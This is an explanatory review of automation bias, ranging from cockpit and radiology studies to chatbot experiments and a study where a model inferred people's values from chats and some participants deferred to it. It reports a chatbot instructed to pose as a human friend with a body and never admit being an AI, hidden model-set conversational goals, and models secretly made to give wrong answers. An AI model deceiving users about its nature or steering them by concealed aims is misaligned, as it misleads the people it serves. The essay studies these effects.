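# Automation bias in conversations with AI systems: why people revise their view of themselves on a model's reasoning

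## What automation bias is, and how it can be measured when the question is about oneself

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on the output of an automated system and to discount information that contradicts it. Psychologists first described it in aviation, and researchers have since found it in doctors reading scans and in people solving puzzles with a chatbot. A newer setting is conversations in which people ask an AI system about themselves, such as what they feel about a partner, which of their values matter most, or whether they are an anxious person. The system gives a judgment, usually with reasons, and some people then change their self-assessment, meaning their own judgment of their feelings, preferences, values, traits or abilities. It is harder to tell whether such a change is automation bias than it is in aviation, where a pilot can check the automated system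 against the gauges.

### From the cockpit to the clinic

Much of the early work came from the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who studied automated flight aids in the 1990s in a programme tied to NASA. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They rely on the machine's signal instead of looking for themselves. This produces errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

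In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka described an experiment that separated this bias from ordinary inattention. Eighty students flew simulated flights, tracking a target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended responses, and half had only the instruments. The researchers told the students with the monitor that it could be wrong but the gauges never were. On six of the hundred events, the monitor gave no prompt. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the monitor's recommendation contradicted the instruments. Students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, and nearly a quarter of them followed it every time.

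Yet the students with the monitor did better overall, giving about 89% correct responses, compared with 84% for those without it. An aid that is usually right helps on most occasions and causes errors on the few when it fails, so an average can hide those errors. The students relied on the monitor even though they underestimated its reliability in announcing events, which they guessed was about 81% when the true figure was 94%.

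A follow-up with 144 students tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member made no difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each recommendation or telling people that they must check. Teaching students about the two types of error cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

Automation bias also affects professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of scans rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Other medical figures are far lower. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which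 clinicians gave up their own correct decision for a computer's wrong one in 6% of cases. The size of the effect depends on the task and on how often the advice is wrong, so a figure from one setting does not carry over to another.

An explanation of complacency from aviation applies poorly to chatbots. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) links complacency, the neglect of an automated task, to situations in which manual tasks compete for the operator's attention, but a person talking to a chatbot about their own life is usually doing nothing else.

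### Chatbots on questions with a right answer

Chatbots have exposed many more people to automation bias. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put weekly use of leading AI systems at 700 million people or more and devoted a section to risks to human autonomy. A chatbot also answers in fluent sentences and gives reasons, whereas a cockpit monitor gives only an alert. Fluency plausibly makes the bias worse, though *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

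Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what people do when a chatbot is wrong. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants in total and used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the original test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could open a chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the model give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short rationale in both cases.

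The first experiment had 359 participants. Those working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. They opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles, and when they did and its answer was faulty, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, although about half of its answers were wrong.

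The 79.8% may overstate how often people gave up their own answers, because they chose when to ask and may have asked mostly when they were stuck and had no answer to give up. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is stronger evidence, because the puzzles that came with bad advice were chosen at random. People consulted the chatbot on 53% of the faulty puzzles and followed it on 80% of those, so they adopted a wrong answer on about 42% of the faulty puzzles. Accuracy fell by about 14 points, so roughly one in three of those wrong answers replaced a right answer the person would otherwise have given. The rest filled a gap or replaced another mistake.

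Limiting each puzzle to 30 seconds lowered accuracy, but the pattern remained. Paying people for correct answers and telling them after each puzzle whether they were right raised their rejection rate for faulty advice from 20.0% to 42.3%. People who trusted AI more also followed its advice more often.

Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts the machine's judgment as their own and stops deliberating. They distinguish it from offloading, where someone uses a tool such as a calculator as part of their own reasoning. The name goes somewhat beyond what they measured, because they scored a trial as surrender whenever a participant followed a wrong answer. A participant who read the rationale closely and found it convincing would get the same score as one who copied the answer without reading.

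People can also decline to answer, which was the main outcome in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). Across five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. They picked details that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. All participants could say "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

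| Study | Participants | How the advice arrived | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, AI available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | On request, from the live model | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | On request, from recorded answers | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 812 | On request, from recorded answers | 17% | 1% |
| 3 | 843 | On request, from recorded answers | 32% | 2% |
| 4 | 853 | Automatically, beside each question | 35% | 1% |

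The figures for Studies 2 to 4 are for participants with no money at stake. Pooled across those groups, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with it 9.2%. Average confidence in Study 2 was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Other participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and broke even by declining to answer. In Study 3, where every question came with a reminder of these terms, they declined more often than participants with no money at stake, both with AI (8%) and without it (41%), but the gap between people with and without AI barely changed.

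Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people need less certainty to commit to an answer when a smoothly worded one is available. That matters for questions about oneself, where "I don't know" is often the honest reply. Someone unsure whether they want children may leave the question open for years, but a chatbot can supply a reasoned answer in seconds. The researchers expect the same effect wherever an AI readily gives a confident reply, but they tested it with only six questions, all about films and chosen to make the model fail, and did not ask participants to judge anything about themselves.

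### When there is no answer key

All of these results depend on someone knowing the right answer, and nobody has an answer key for "how much do I value security?" In Skitka's experiment, the evidence against the monitor came from gauges that the researchers guaranteed were accurate. When the question is about oneself, the evidence against the model is largely the person's own sense of the matter, which nobody can guarantee. Suppose someone rates the importance of security at 5 on a seven-point scale, reads a model's estimate of 2, and settles on 3. They may have corrected a mistake or made one. Omissions are even harder to detect. If a model's description of someone leaves out their loyalty to their family, and they don't think to add it, the data won't show that anything was missed.

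It also matters whether the question is about a belief, a preference or a value. A belief is something a person takes to be true, and many beliefs, like the one about the turtle, can be checked. A preference is a choice of one thing over another, and a single decision between two jobs can reveal it. A value is what a person considers important across situations. No single decision reveals it, since someone who cares a great deal about security may still take the riskier job because the other one is dull. Self-ratings add a complication, because "Security matters a great deal to me" is a belief *about* a value. An AI's account may change that belief without changing the value, or change only how the person uses the rating scale.

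There is no answer key for how people should see themselves, so researchers need another way to measure the effect of a model's reasoning. The simplest is to have people rate themselves before and after reading it. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMPs Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) describes a similar design in medicine, a 2014 exercise by Goddard in which clinicians prescribed for 20 hypothetical cases, saw computer advice that might be wrong, and could then change the prescription. Without correct answers like the ones in that exercise, self-ratings can show whether people changed their view, in which direction and how far, but not whether the new rating is better. Measuring the change also requires a comparison group, because people asked the same question twice often give different answers. Their mood shifts, or the first asking sets them thinking, and extreme first ratings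 tend to drift back towards the middle. A group that rates itself twice and reads nothing in between shows how much ratings change without the model's reasoning.

Another substitute is feedback that the researcher knows to be false. If a participant's "AI profile" is drawn at random, it contains no information about that participant, so someone who moves towards it cannot be discovering a truth. This restores part of the answer key and is the nearest equivalent to Shaw and Nave's faulty answers. However, a real model's account usually gets something right, so people may resist an invented one more, or accept it more readily if the researcher has written it vaguely enough to fit anyone. Moving towards false feedback is not necessarily foolish either, since a person who has been given good reason to think a test accurate has some reason to heed it. The method also requires deceiving people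 about themselves, which limits how personal the feedback can be and how long the deception can last.

Later behaviour is the most demanding substitute. A month after the person in the example lowered their rating for security, a researcher might offer them a choice between a fixed payment and a gamble. If people who read the AI's account choose differently from a comparison group, the account changed their behaviour as well as their ratings. But behaviour has many causes and values predict single choices poorly, so finding no difference proves little. Finding a difference doesn't show which rating was originally right, because someone who comes to believe they care little for security may start to act that way.

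Aviation research gives a reason to distrust people's own accounts of whether a machine swayed them. *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) reported on pilots who received a false engine-fire message during simulated flights. Researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available, yet virtually all of them shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

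### Weight on advice

Where there are ratings before and after, and the model's estimate is on the same scale, researchers can express the movement as a single number. Weight on advice is the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that a person covers:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

For the person who began at 5, read the model's 2 and ended at 3, the weight is (3 − 5) / (2 − 5) = −2 / −3, or 0.67, meaning that they moved two thirds of the way to the model's answer. A weight of 0 means that the person did not move, 0.5 that they moved halfway, and 1 that they adopted the model's answer. A negative weight means that they moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 that they moved past it. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal for the finding that people typically move only about a third of the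 way towards an adviser, often less than would be best for accuracy. A weight of 0.67 is high by comparison, but the comparison is loose because "best for accuracy" assumes that there is a known correct answer.

The formula also works poorly in some common cases. When the model agrees with the person, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, so the formula can't measure whether the model made people surer of what they already thought. When the two answers are close together, a small change can produce a large weight. Moving from 5 to 4 gives a weight of 1 if the advice was 4, but only 0.33 if it was 2. Averages can also mislead, because a mean of 0.33 may come from a group in which everyone moved a third of the way towards the model's answer, or from one in which a third of the people adopted that answer and the rest ignored it.

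Drift has to be subtracted from the total. Suppose that people who first answer 5 average 4.5 when they rate themselves again without any advice. With advice of 2, that drift alone would produce a weight of 0.17, leaving only about 0.50 of the original 0.67 attributable to the model.

### What else can move a rating

Even a corrected weight shows only that the model's account moved people, not that they deferred to it. Deference means changing a judgment towards the model's *because the model gave it*. It may be warranted or unwarranted, and measuring how much weight people give a model on a question about their inner life doesn't settle how much it deserves. Shaw similarly told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that surrendering to AI is not the same as using it irrationally.

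Learning can produce the same numbers. A model might point out that its user has turned down two better-paid jobs to keep a pension, and the user might then raise their rating for security. They have responded to a fact about their own life, and would have done the same if a friend had mentioned it or they had remembered it themselves. In persuasion, the user changes their rating because of the model's argument, whether or not it is sound. Quattrociocchi, who co-authored the film-question experiments, said of studies of chatbots and political attitudes that the systems are effective because they produce dense streams of information, true or not. Someone can be persuaded by many arguments while caring very little that a machine produced them.

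Politeness to the experimenter is probably the hardest rival explanation to exclude. A participant who reads a page of analysis about themselves and is then asked the same question again can guess that the study is about change. They may shift their answer by a point to please the experimenter, without changing their mind.

Different comparisons can separate deference, learning, persuasion and politeness. To isolate deference, a researcher can give everyone the same text and tell some of them that an AI wrote it and others that a stranger did. Any difference in how much the two groups change their self-ratings then comes from the stated source. To measure the effect of the reasons, the researcher can remove them while keeping the AI label and the conclusion the same. That effect includes both learning and persuasion, and separating the two requires checking whether the reasons are true of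 the person. Politeness should have less effect when people give their second rating anonymously, or weeks later in a survey that seems unrelated to the first.

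## What happened when people read an AI's account of their values

In 2025, a group of mostly young adults spent about a month texting a chatbot called Day. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) used the chats of 22 of them to study who steers a conversation between a person and a chatbot. A companion study from the same research programme at ETH Zürich examined what the chats revealed about the values of 20 participants, 19 of whom were in both studies.

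Participants in the values study answered a standard questionnaire about their own values. A model then used the chats to answer the same questionnaire on their behalf, and participants read its scores and reasons in an interview. Some came to doubt their own answers, some found they had misread a question, and some told the interviewer that the model was wrong.

### A month of texting with Day

Day ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Its instructions told it to act as the participant's best friend, to claim to have a body that eats, sleeps and feels pain, and never to identify itself as an AI. It had to keep its replies to three sentences or fewer, and it could say it was bored and change the subject.

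A different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, planned the conversations. Before each session, it read everything the participant had written and produced a profile of them, a list of shared memories and a set of goals for Day to pursue. Depending on the version of the planning prompt, Day was to explore familiar topics more deeply or look for new ones. Yun and colleagues explain that participants did not learn about these goals until an interview after the month of chatting.

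The researchers describe the chats as casual talk in which values came up without probing, and Day's basic instructions did not mention values. But the planning prompt for deeper conversations asked Gemini to identify the person's "core motivations, fears, values", so some of the material came up less incidentally than it would in an ordinary chat about someone's day.

The researchers asked participants to complete at least eight sessions of five minutes or more. On average, participants completed 8.5 sessions over 24 days, sent 159 messages and spent 3.3 hours talking to Day. Topics included rodeos, takeaway food, burnout and guilt over a PhD.

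### Schwartz's questionnaire

The questionnaire was the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory treats values as broad goals that people share but rank differently. It has 57 one-sentence descriptions of a person, such as "It is important to her to be wealthy". Respondents rate how much that person resembles them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Three descriptions measure each of 19 values, and the wealth item is one of the three for power over resources.

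Some people give high ratings to almost everything, so the researchers scored each value relative to the person's own average:

centred score = mean of the value's three answers − mean of all 57 answers

Suppose someone answers 2, 3 and 1 on the three items about resources, for a mean of 2.0. If they average 4.2 across the whole questionnaire, their centred score is −2.2, and wealth ranks low among their values. If someone else gives the same three answers but averages 2.5 overall, their score is only −0.5. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), which used the questionnaire with 959 people in the United States, also interprets its scores as relative.

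Centring survey scores corrects for a habit of rating everything high or low, but not for a habit of staying near the middle. One participant, P5, thought she had stayed near the middle because of how Koreans answer surveys. She preferred the model's chart of her values to her own, and said that if she took the survey again she might be more opinionated, "like the AI did".

### Charts first, reasons afterwards

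No more than a day before each interview, Gemini 2.5 Pro was prompted to answer each of the 57 items as if it were the participant, with a reply in that person's voice, a score from 1 to 6, a confidence level and evidence from the chats. The interview took about 90 minutes over Zoom and began with a map of the topics that the model had extracted from the participant's conversations.

Participants then rated AI-written answers to five questions, two about society and three they had written themselves to vet new friends. Each question had four answers, shown in shuffled order. The model based one on the chats, one on the participant's questionnaire scores and one on random scores, and wrote another to express the opposite of the participant's views. On the participants' own questions, the answers based on chats averaged 4.83 out of 6 for resemblance, those based on random scores 3.70 and the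 opposite ones 2.27.

The random answers are the closest the study came to feedback known to be false. Participants rated them well below the answers based on their chats, so they were not accepting everything they were shown. But the random answers, which used no information about the person, still scored slightly above the middle of the scale. P2 and P7 found them general enough to "encompass any kind of value".

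Participants compared value charts last. They looked at pairs of radar charts without knowing the source of either, and picked the one that represented them better. The pairs were their own chart and its inverse, the model's chart and its inverse, and finally their own chart and the model's. In the final pair, 15 of the 20 participants chose their own chart over the model's. If everyone had picked at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

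Participants made this choice before reading any of the model's reasons, so they were responding to its scores alone. Some may have recognised their own chart because they remembered their answers, which would make the model look worse than it was. After choosing, participants learned which chart was which. For every item, they could then open the model's reply and reasoning, shown with both scores and a label marking them as similar or different. Where the scores differed, the interviewers asked whether the gap revealed a blind spot in the participant's self-knowledge or a limitation of the AI.

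### How close the model came

The model's ranking of people's values correlated at about 0.58 with their own ranking, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Its answers matched theirs exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. The second figure is less impressive given that two people answering at random, using all six ratings equally often, would be within a point of each other 44% of the time. Chance agreement is usually higher still when answers cluster at one end of the scale.

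Weighted kappa corrects for this. In the version that the researchers used, large disagreements count for much more than small ones:

weighted kappa = 1 − (mean squared gap between paired answers) / (mean squared gap expected by chance)

The gap expected by chance is roughly the gap you would get by comparing each participant's answers with the model's answers for another participant chosen at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means the model's answers fitted the right person no better than they fitted a random one.

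| Value | Weighted kappa | Exact matches | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 0.48 | 28.6% | 58.7% |
| Achievement | 0.41 | 46.0% | 79.4% |
| Universalism: nature | 0.26 | 36.5% | 69.8% |
| Power: dominance | 0.23 | 23.8% | 55.6% |
| Power: resources | 0.11 | 22.2% | 49.2% |
| Security: societal | 0.08 | 20.6% | 54.0% |
| Face (avoiding humiliation) | 0.07 | 19.0% | 50.8% |
| Self-direction: thought | 0.01 | 38.1% | 74.6% |

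The last row shows why the correction matters. On forming one's own opinions, the model came within a point of people's answers three times out of four, yet its kappa was almost zero. Presumably nearly everyone in the group rated this value highly, so the model could come close by guessing high without telling one participant from another. (The percentages only work out for 63 comparisons per value, which is three items for 21 people, so the table seems to include one person beyond the 20.)

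The researchers also checked whether answers to the three items for each value tended to go together. The model was about as consistent as the participants, with a median of 0.78 against their 0.72, where the maximum is 1. Consistency is a poor guide to accuracy here, because on societal security the model scored 0.79 and the participants 0.71, yet their answers barely agreed. On resources, the model fell to −0.12 because it separated wanting the power that money brings from wanting to show off expensive things, which participants mostly treated as one thing.

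Agreement is often low when anyone tries to read values from text. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had 1,079 people label the values expressed in 5,211 social media posts. The participants agreed little with one another, and language models agreed little with them. The participants read posts rather than a month of someone's conversations, so the comparison only suggests how hard the task is.

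### P6 and national security

One societal security item describes a person for whom it is important "that their country is secure and stable". P6, a PhD student, had rated it 5 out of 6, and the model rated it 2. Writing as P6, the model explained that this was "not really something I think about". The subject had never come up in his chats. P6 read the explanation and said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

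The researchers call this a clear example of automation bias. They argue that the model assumed P6 didn't hold the value because he hadn't talked about it, and that its fluent explanation led him to doubt a view he held. The group's results support the first claim, since the model's scores for this value barely agreed with what participants reported about themselves (kappa = 0.08). That could be because participants judged their own values poorly, but the study doesn't show that the model judged them better.

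A person's silence on a subject can be evidence that they don't care about it, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely they were to mention it if they did. Suppose that in a month of small talk, someone who cares about national security has a 10% chance of mentioning it, and someone who doesn't care has a 2% chance. If we start out thinking it 50% likely that a person cares, their silence lowers that only to 48%. For a topic such as ambition, the chances of mentioning it might be 80% and 20%, and silence would lower the probability from 50% to 20%. These percentages are made up, but a student texting a bot that asks about his day seems unlikely to bring up national security even if he cares about it.

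P6 had also given the model little information. He sent 70 messages, the fewest of any participant, and Day's questions heavily influenced what he wrote about. Yun and colleagues conclude that control over these chats shifted between the person and the bot. A missing topic may therefore reflect what Day asked as much as what P6 cared about.

The scoring prompt probably made the problem worse, because it required a number from 1 to 6 for every item, even when the chats contained nothing relevant. A similar system in *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) rates ten values from people's real message histories, but lets the model answer "No data". In pilot tests without that option, models gave artificially low ratings to values that people had not discussed.

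Another possible source of the low score is Gemini's own tendencies. *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) reports that people tend to prioritise national security while language models often reject it, so Gemini may have filled the gap with its own leaning. The Day researchers also noticed that their models overstated people's attachment to autonomy and understated their attachment to tradition and power. Their study can't separate the models' own tendencies from the effect of silence.

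The model did not always give the item a low score when a participant had not discussed its subject. P3 had never discussed national security as such, but both he and the model answered 5. The model had drawn on his interest in a wartime strategy game, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. P3 was impressed that it had recognised a concern for stability that was not "mindless flag-waving".

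P6 agreed that he doesn't think about national security, which he was well placed to know. But the model's score depended on the further claim that national security isn't important to him, and he seems to have accepted that too without noticing the extra step. The further claim is doubtful because people often value things they rarely think about. Someone in good health may go months without thinking about it and still rate it as very important.

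He had some reason to distrust his first answers. He thought people skew their survey answers to make themselves feel better, whereas a model reading chats goes wrong because it lacks "context and data". He also thought the model had detected an ambition to be rich that he had been talking himself out of, and that it sometimes described his real position better than he had. But on national security the model did go wrong because it lacked data, and he still deferred to it, even though he had preferred his own chart in the blind comparison.

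Nobody asked P6 to rate the item again, so it is unknown whether he changed his mind for longer than a moment. Changing his answer to the model's rating of 2 would have lowered his centred score for societal security by 0.95, a large shift for a single answer out of 57.

### When the mistake was in reading the question

Other participants changed their answers because they thought they had misunderstood the questions. P2 saw that the model had interpreted the items about leadership differently than she had, and concluded, "probably it's my fault... I read badly some questions". She was also unsure what the items about resources meant. After asking the researcher for a definition, she said she would have answered as the model had. P17 read the model's reasoning and found that he had also misunderstood some of the questions.

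These revisions have much better grounds than P6's. Someone else can check what a sentence in a questionnaire means, and P2 did check with the researcher. She and P17 may have seen themselves the same way throughout and recorded their values wrongly the first time. If the study had included a second round of ratings, their corrections would still have looked the same as a change of mind like P6's, because in both cases the new scores would have moved towards the model's.

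Other participants also had trouble with the wording of the item that P6 reconsidered. P16 found "secure and stable" hard to rate and asked, "Do I sound like a Republican if I say I want that?" She thought a society should be energetic and that this would make it stable in the long run. Several participants said that changing one word would have flipped their answer to an item. This sensitivity to wording is another reason not to treat P6's original 5 as a firm baseline.

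P9's case falls between a misreading and a change of view. She rated the importance of caring for nature 5, and the model rated it 2 for her. She thought the discrepancy was fair because, although she cared a lot, she was "not doing much to contribute" to the cause. The explanation had made her notice a difference between caring and acting. But the item was about how important it is to care for nature, so her first answer may still have been right.

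### Participants who kept their own scores

P10 rejected one of the model's most confident answers. On the item about never being shamed, she had given herself a 3, and the model gave her a 6 with a stated confidence of 95%. Its explanation quoted her statement "I literally exist as if I'm embarrassed to exist" and cited her guilt, her habit of pleasing people and her fear of seeming dramatic. P10 kept her score, saying, "I don't really care about what other people think of me."

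The researchers side with P10, concluding that the model confused private shame with concern for public image. P12 drew the same distinction when he disputed the model's description of him. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but they had no independent way to check it for P10, just as they had none for P6. A sceptical friend who had read the same chats might think that she cares more about what others think than she admits. Her refusal shows that a confident, detailed explanation does not always persuade people, but it does not show whether she was right to refuse.

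P19 objected to the strength of the model's claim about him. On wanting the power to make people do what he wants, he had given himself 2 and the model gave him 5. Its evidence was that he liked to "psychoanalyse" the chatbot and provoke reactions from it. He recognised the style of the reply as his own but thought the score was far too high for a playful habit. P1 laughed when the model cited a cheap kebab he had eaten for lunch as a sign that he didn't care about wealth. "Why is this related to wealth?" he asked. He had given the item 5 and the model had given it 2.

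The kind of evidence they saw may not fully explain the difference between these participants and P6. P10, P19 and P1 could each point to a remark or a meal and say that the model had misinterpreted it, whereas P6 had only a gap in the evidence, with nothing specific to dispute. But P14 also faced a gap, and he still disputed the model's score. He had given caring for nature 6, and the model gave it 2. He objected that it had overlooked his conversations with Day about meditation, which he thought had obvious links with nature. He had preferred the model's chart to his own in the blind comparison, so a good opinion of its overall portrait didn't stop him from rejecting a part of it.

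Koo and colleagues saw a similar mix of reactions among their 18 participants, who explored a separate value profile for each of their relationships and could open the messages behind every rating. One participant found some profiles "completely opposite" to his questionnaire answers. After reading the model's notes alongside the conversations, he said he couldn't dispute the logic. He hadn't been thinking about all of those conversations when he filled in the questionnaire. Another participant rejected a low rating on concern for others because the model had taken a joke with his mother literally.

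The participant who gave way had more evidence than P6 did. He was looking at things he had written to people he knew, and they reminded him of conversations he had forgotten. The profiles also described something different, the values a person expresses with a particular friend, boss or parent. Someone can show little ambition in messages to a friend and still value achievement highly. One of Koo's participants said this about himself, and he didn't need to decide which profile was correct.

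### What the study measured before and after

The values study gives good reason to believe that people sometimes revise what they think about themselves after reading a model's reasons, but it doesn't show how often. The researchers write that "several" participants reconsidered, without giving a count, and they selected the quotations from long interviews. They didn't ask anyone to fill in the questionnaire again afterwards, and they had no comparison group that read a different explanation or none at all. So the interviews can't show whether participants deferred to the model, learned something, were persuaded, or would have reconsidered anyway.

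The setting also encouraged second thoughts. The researchers recruited through personal and professional networks, so some participants may have wanted to agree with the interviewer. The screen highlighted disagreements, and the question about blind spots prompted people to consider that they were the ones who were wrong. But participants readily laughed at the kebab, and the blind-spot question offered the model's limitations as an equally acceptable answer.

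Participants were aged 20 to 29, with an average age of 23, and were comfortable with technology. Many were starting a degree or a career or moving to another country. People at that stage may be unusually open to a new description of themselves, and older people with more settled views might have reacted differently. The accuracy figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, and a newer model might make fewer mistakes or produce more persuasive arguments for them.

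The questions that the researchers asked both before and after the study were about AI. Agreement that chatbots are helpful for understanding one's own thoughts and feelings rose the most, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.51), with a quarter of participants moving to "strongly agree". The size of this change is very uncertain because it was the largest of several, and the study had only 20 participants and no comparison group. Afterwards, 65% agreed that AI systems can understand human values, and 35% agreed that AI systems can have them.

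The researchers write that participants were "explicitly rewriting their self-understanding" after reading the explanations, and cite a chart of survey responses. The chart shows that participants became more confident that an AI could understand their personal values, which is a change in their opinion of AI. P3 could have changed his opinion in this way without revising any answer he had given about himself. The evidence for rewritten self-understanding comes from what P6 and others said in the interviews.

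## Why people's accounts of themselves can be changed

P6 deferred to a model about his own view of national security, even though he would seem to be the better authority and the model had no direct evidence of that view. Psychologists found similar weaknesses in self-reports long before chatbots existed. People often work out why they did something instead of remembering it, and they sometimes infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. They may also defend an answer they never gave, or recognise themselves in a description that would fit almost anyone. None of the experiments behind these findings used a language model, so applying them to chatbots is an inference.

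### Explaining one's own choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone denied it, "usually with a worried glance at the interviewer".

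In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Students who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, learning the relevant pair raised the frequency of the target answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said things like "My mother uses Tide" or "I like the Tide box".

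Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When asked why they chose something, people pick a cause that seems plausible. Their answer is correct when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it is neither, as when a stocking's position on a table influences whether they choose it.

The word experiment supports a weaker conclusion than this. If 10% of students would have given the target answer anyway and 20% gave it after learning the word pair, then about half of those 20% didn't need the cue. Their mothers may really have used Tide. No student could tell by introspection which half they were in, because the effect shows up only when researchers compare groups. Nisbett and Wilson also admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of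 what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique, objects on different grounds to how researchers have used the stocking experiment. It argues that they confuse the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process. A shopper might be well aware of comparing the stockings and choosing one, yet not know what caused the choice. The paper adds that explaining a choice afterwards involves reasoning and memory, so mistakes in the explanation don't show that introspection failed.

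Even on this narrower reading, the experiments help explain why an outsider's account can seem as plausible as a person's own. If people explain their choices with the same everyday theories that an observer would use, they have no inner record to check the observer's version against. This applies well to a question like "Why did I leave that job?" but less well to "How important is security to me?", which is about what someone values rather than what caused them to value it.

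### Inferring attitudes from behaviour

The psychologist Daryl Bem extended the idea from causes to attitudes. According to his self-perception theory, people learn what they think partly by watching what they do, much as they learn what someone else thinks. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) trace the theory to Bem's 1967 reinterpretation of experiments on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs.

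In a typical dissonance experiment, people write an essay opposing their own view. Those who believe they chose freely to write it tend to move towards the essay's position afterwards, while those who had to write it, or received a large payment, do not. Dissonance theorists thought the writers changed their view to relieve discomfort. Bem thought they could do so without any discomfort, because they saw that they had argued for a position without being forced to and concluded that they must agree with it.

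Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment that Bem and Keith McConnell ran in 1970. People stated their attitude, and a week later some of them wrote an essay. The researchers then asked what their attitude had been the week before. A comparison group remembered accurately. The essay writers had changed their attitudes substantially, but they reported their new attitude as the one they had always held.

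This result doesn't settle which theory is right, since people might relieve discomfort without noticing it. Greenwald (1975) argued that the theories make opposite predictions when people are reminded of their original attitude. If dissonance drives the change, the reminder should increase it by sharpening the conflict. If self-perception drives the change, the reminder should reduce it, because Bem and McConnell held that people rely on their behaviour only to the extent that "information from internal cues is weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". Bem's theory implies that recalling a few relevant experiences before reading a chatbot's account of one's values should offer some protection.

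A 1967 experiment came closer to an automated account of a person's feelings. Stuart Valins and Alice Ray showed slides to people who feared snakes while playing a fake heartbeat that they said was the person's own, amplified. It sped up when the word "SHOCK" appeared, just before a real electric shock, but stayed steady when a snake appeared. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who had heard the same sounds but believed they were meaningless noise.

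But when the experimenters asked them how frightened they were of snakes, they did not report feeling less afraid. In most of the similar studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, people's behaviour or bodily reactions changed, but there was no reliable difference in what they said about themselves. This makes it harder to use self-perception to explain revised self-reports. P6, by contrast, changed what he said, and nobody observed what he did afterwards.

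Still, a month of chat messages is a record of behaviour, and users may draw conclusions about themselves when a model quotes from it. P9 similarly judged herself by her behaviour when she accepted a low score for caring about nature because she wasn't doing much for the cause.

### Defending an answer one never gave

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on some trials they used sleight of hand to swap in the other one. People pointed out the swap 13% of the time, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025). On most of the remaining trials, people explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. Johansson and Hall called it choice blindness when people fail to notice that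 their recorded choice has changed and then defend the new one.

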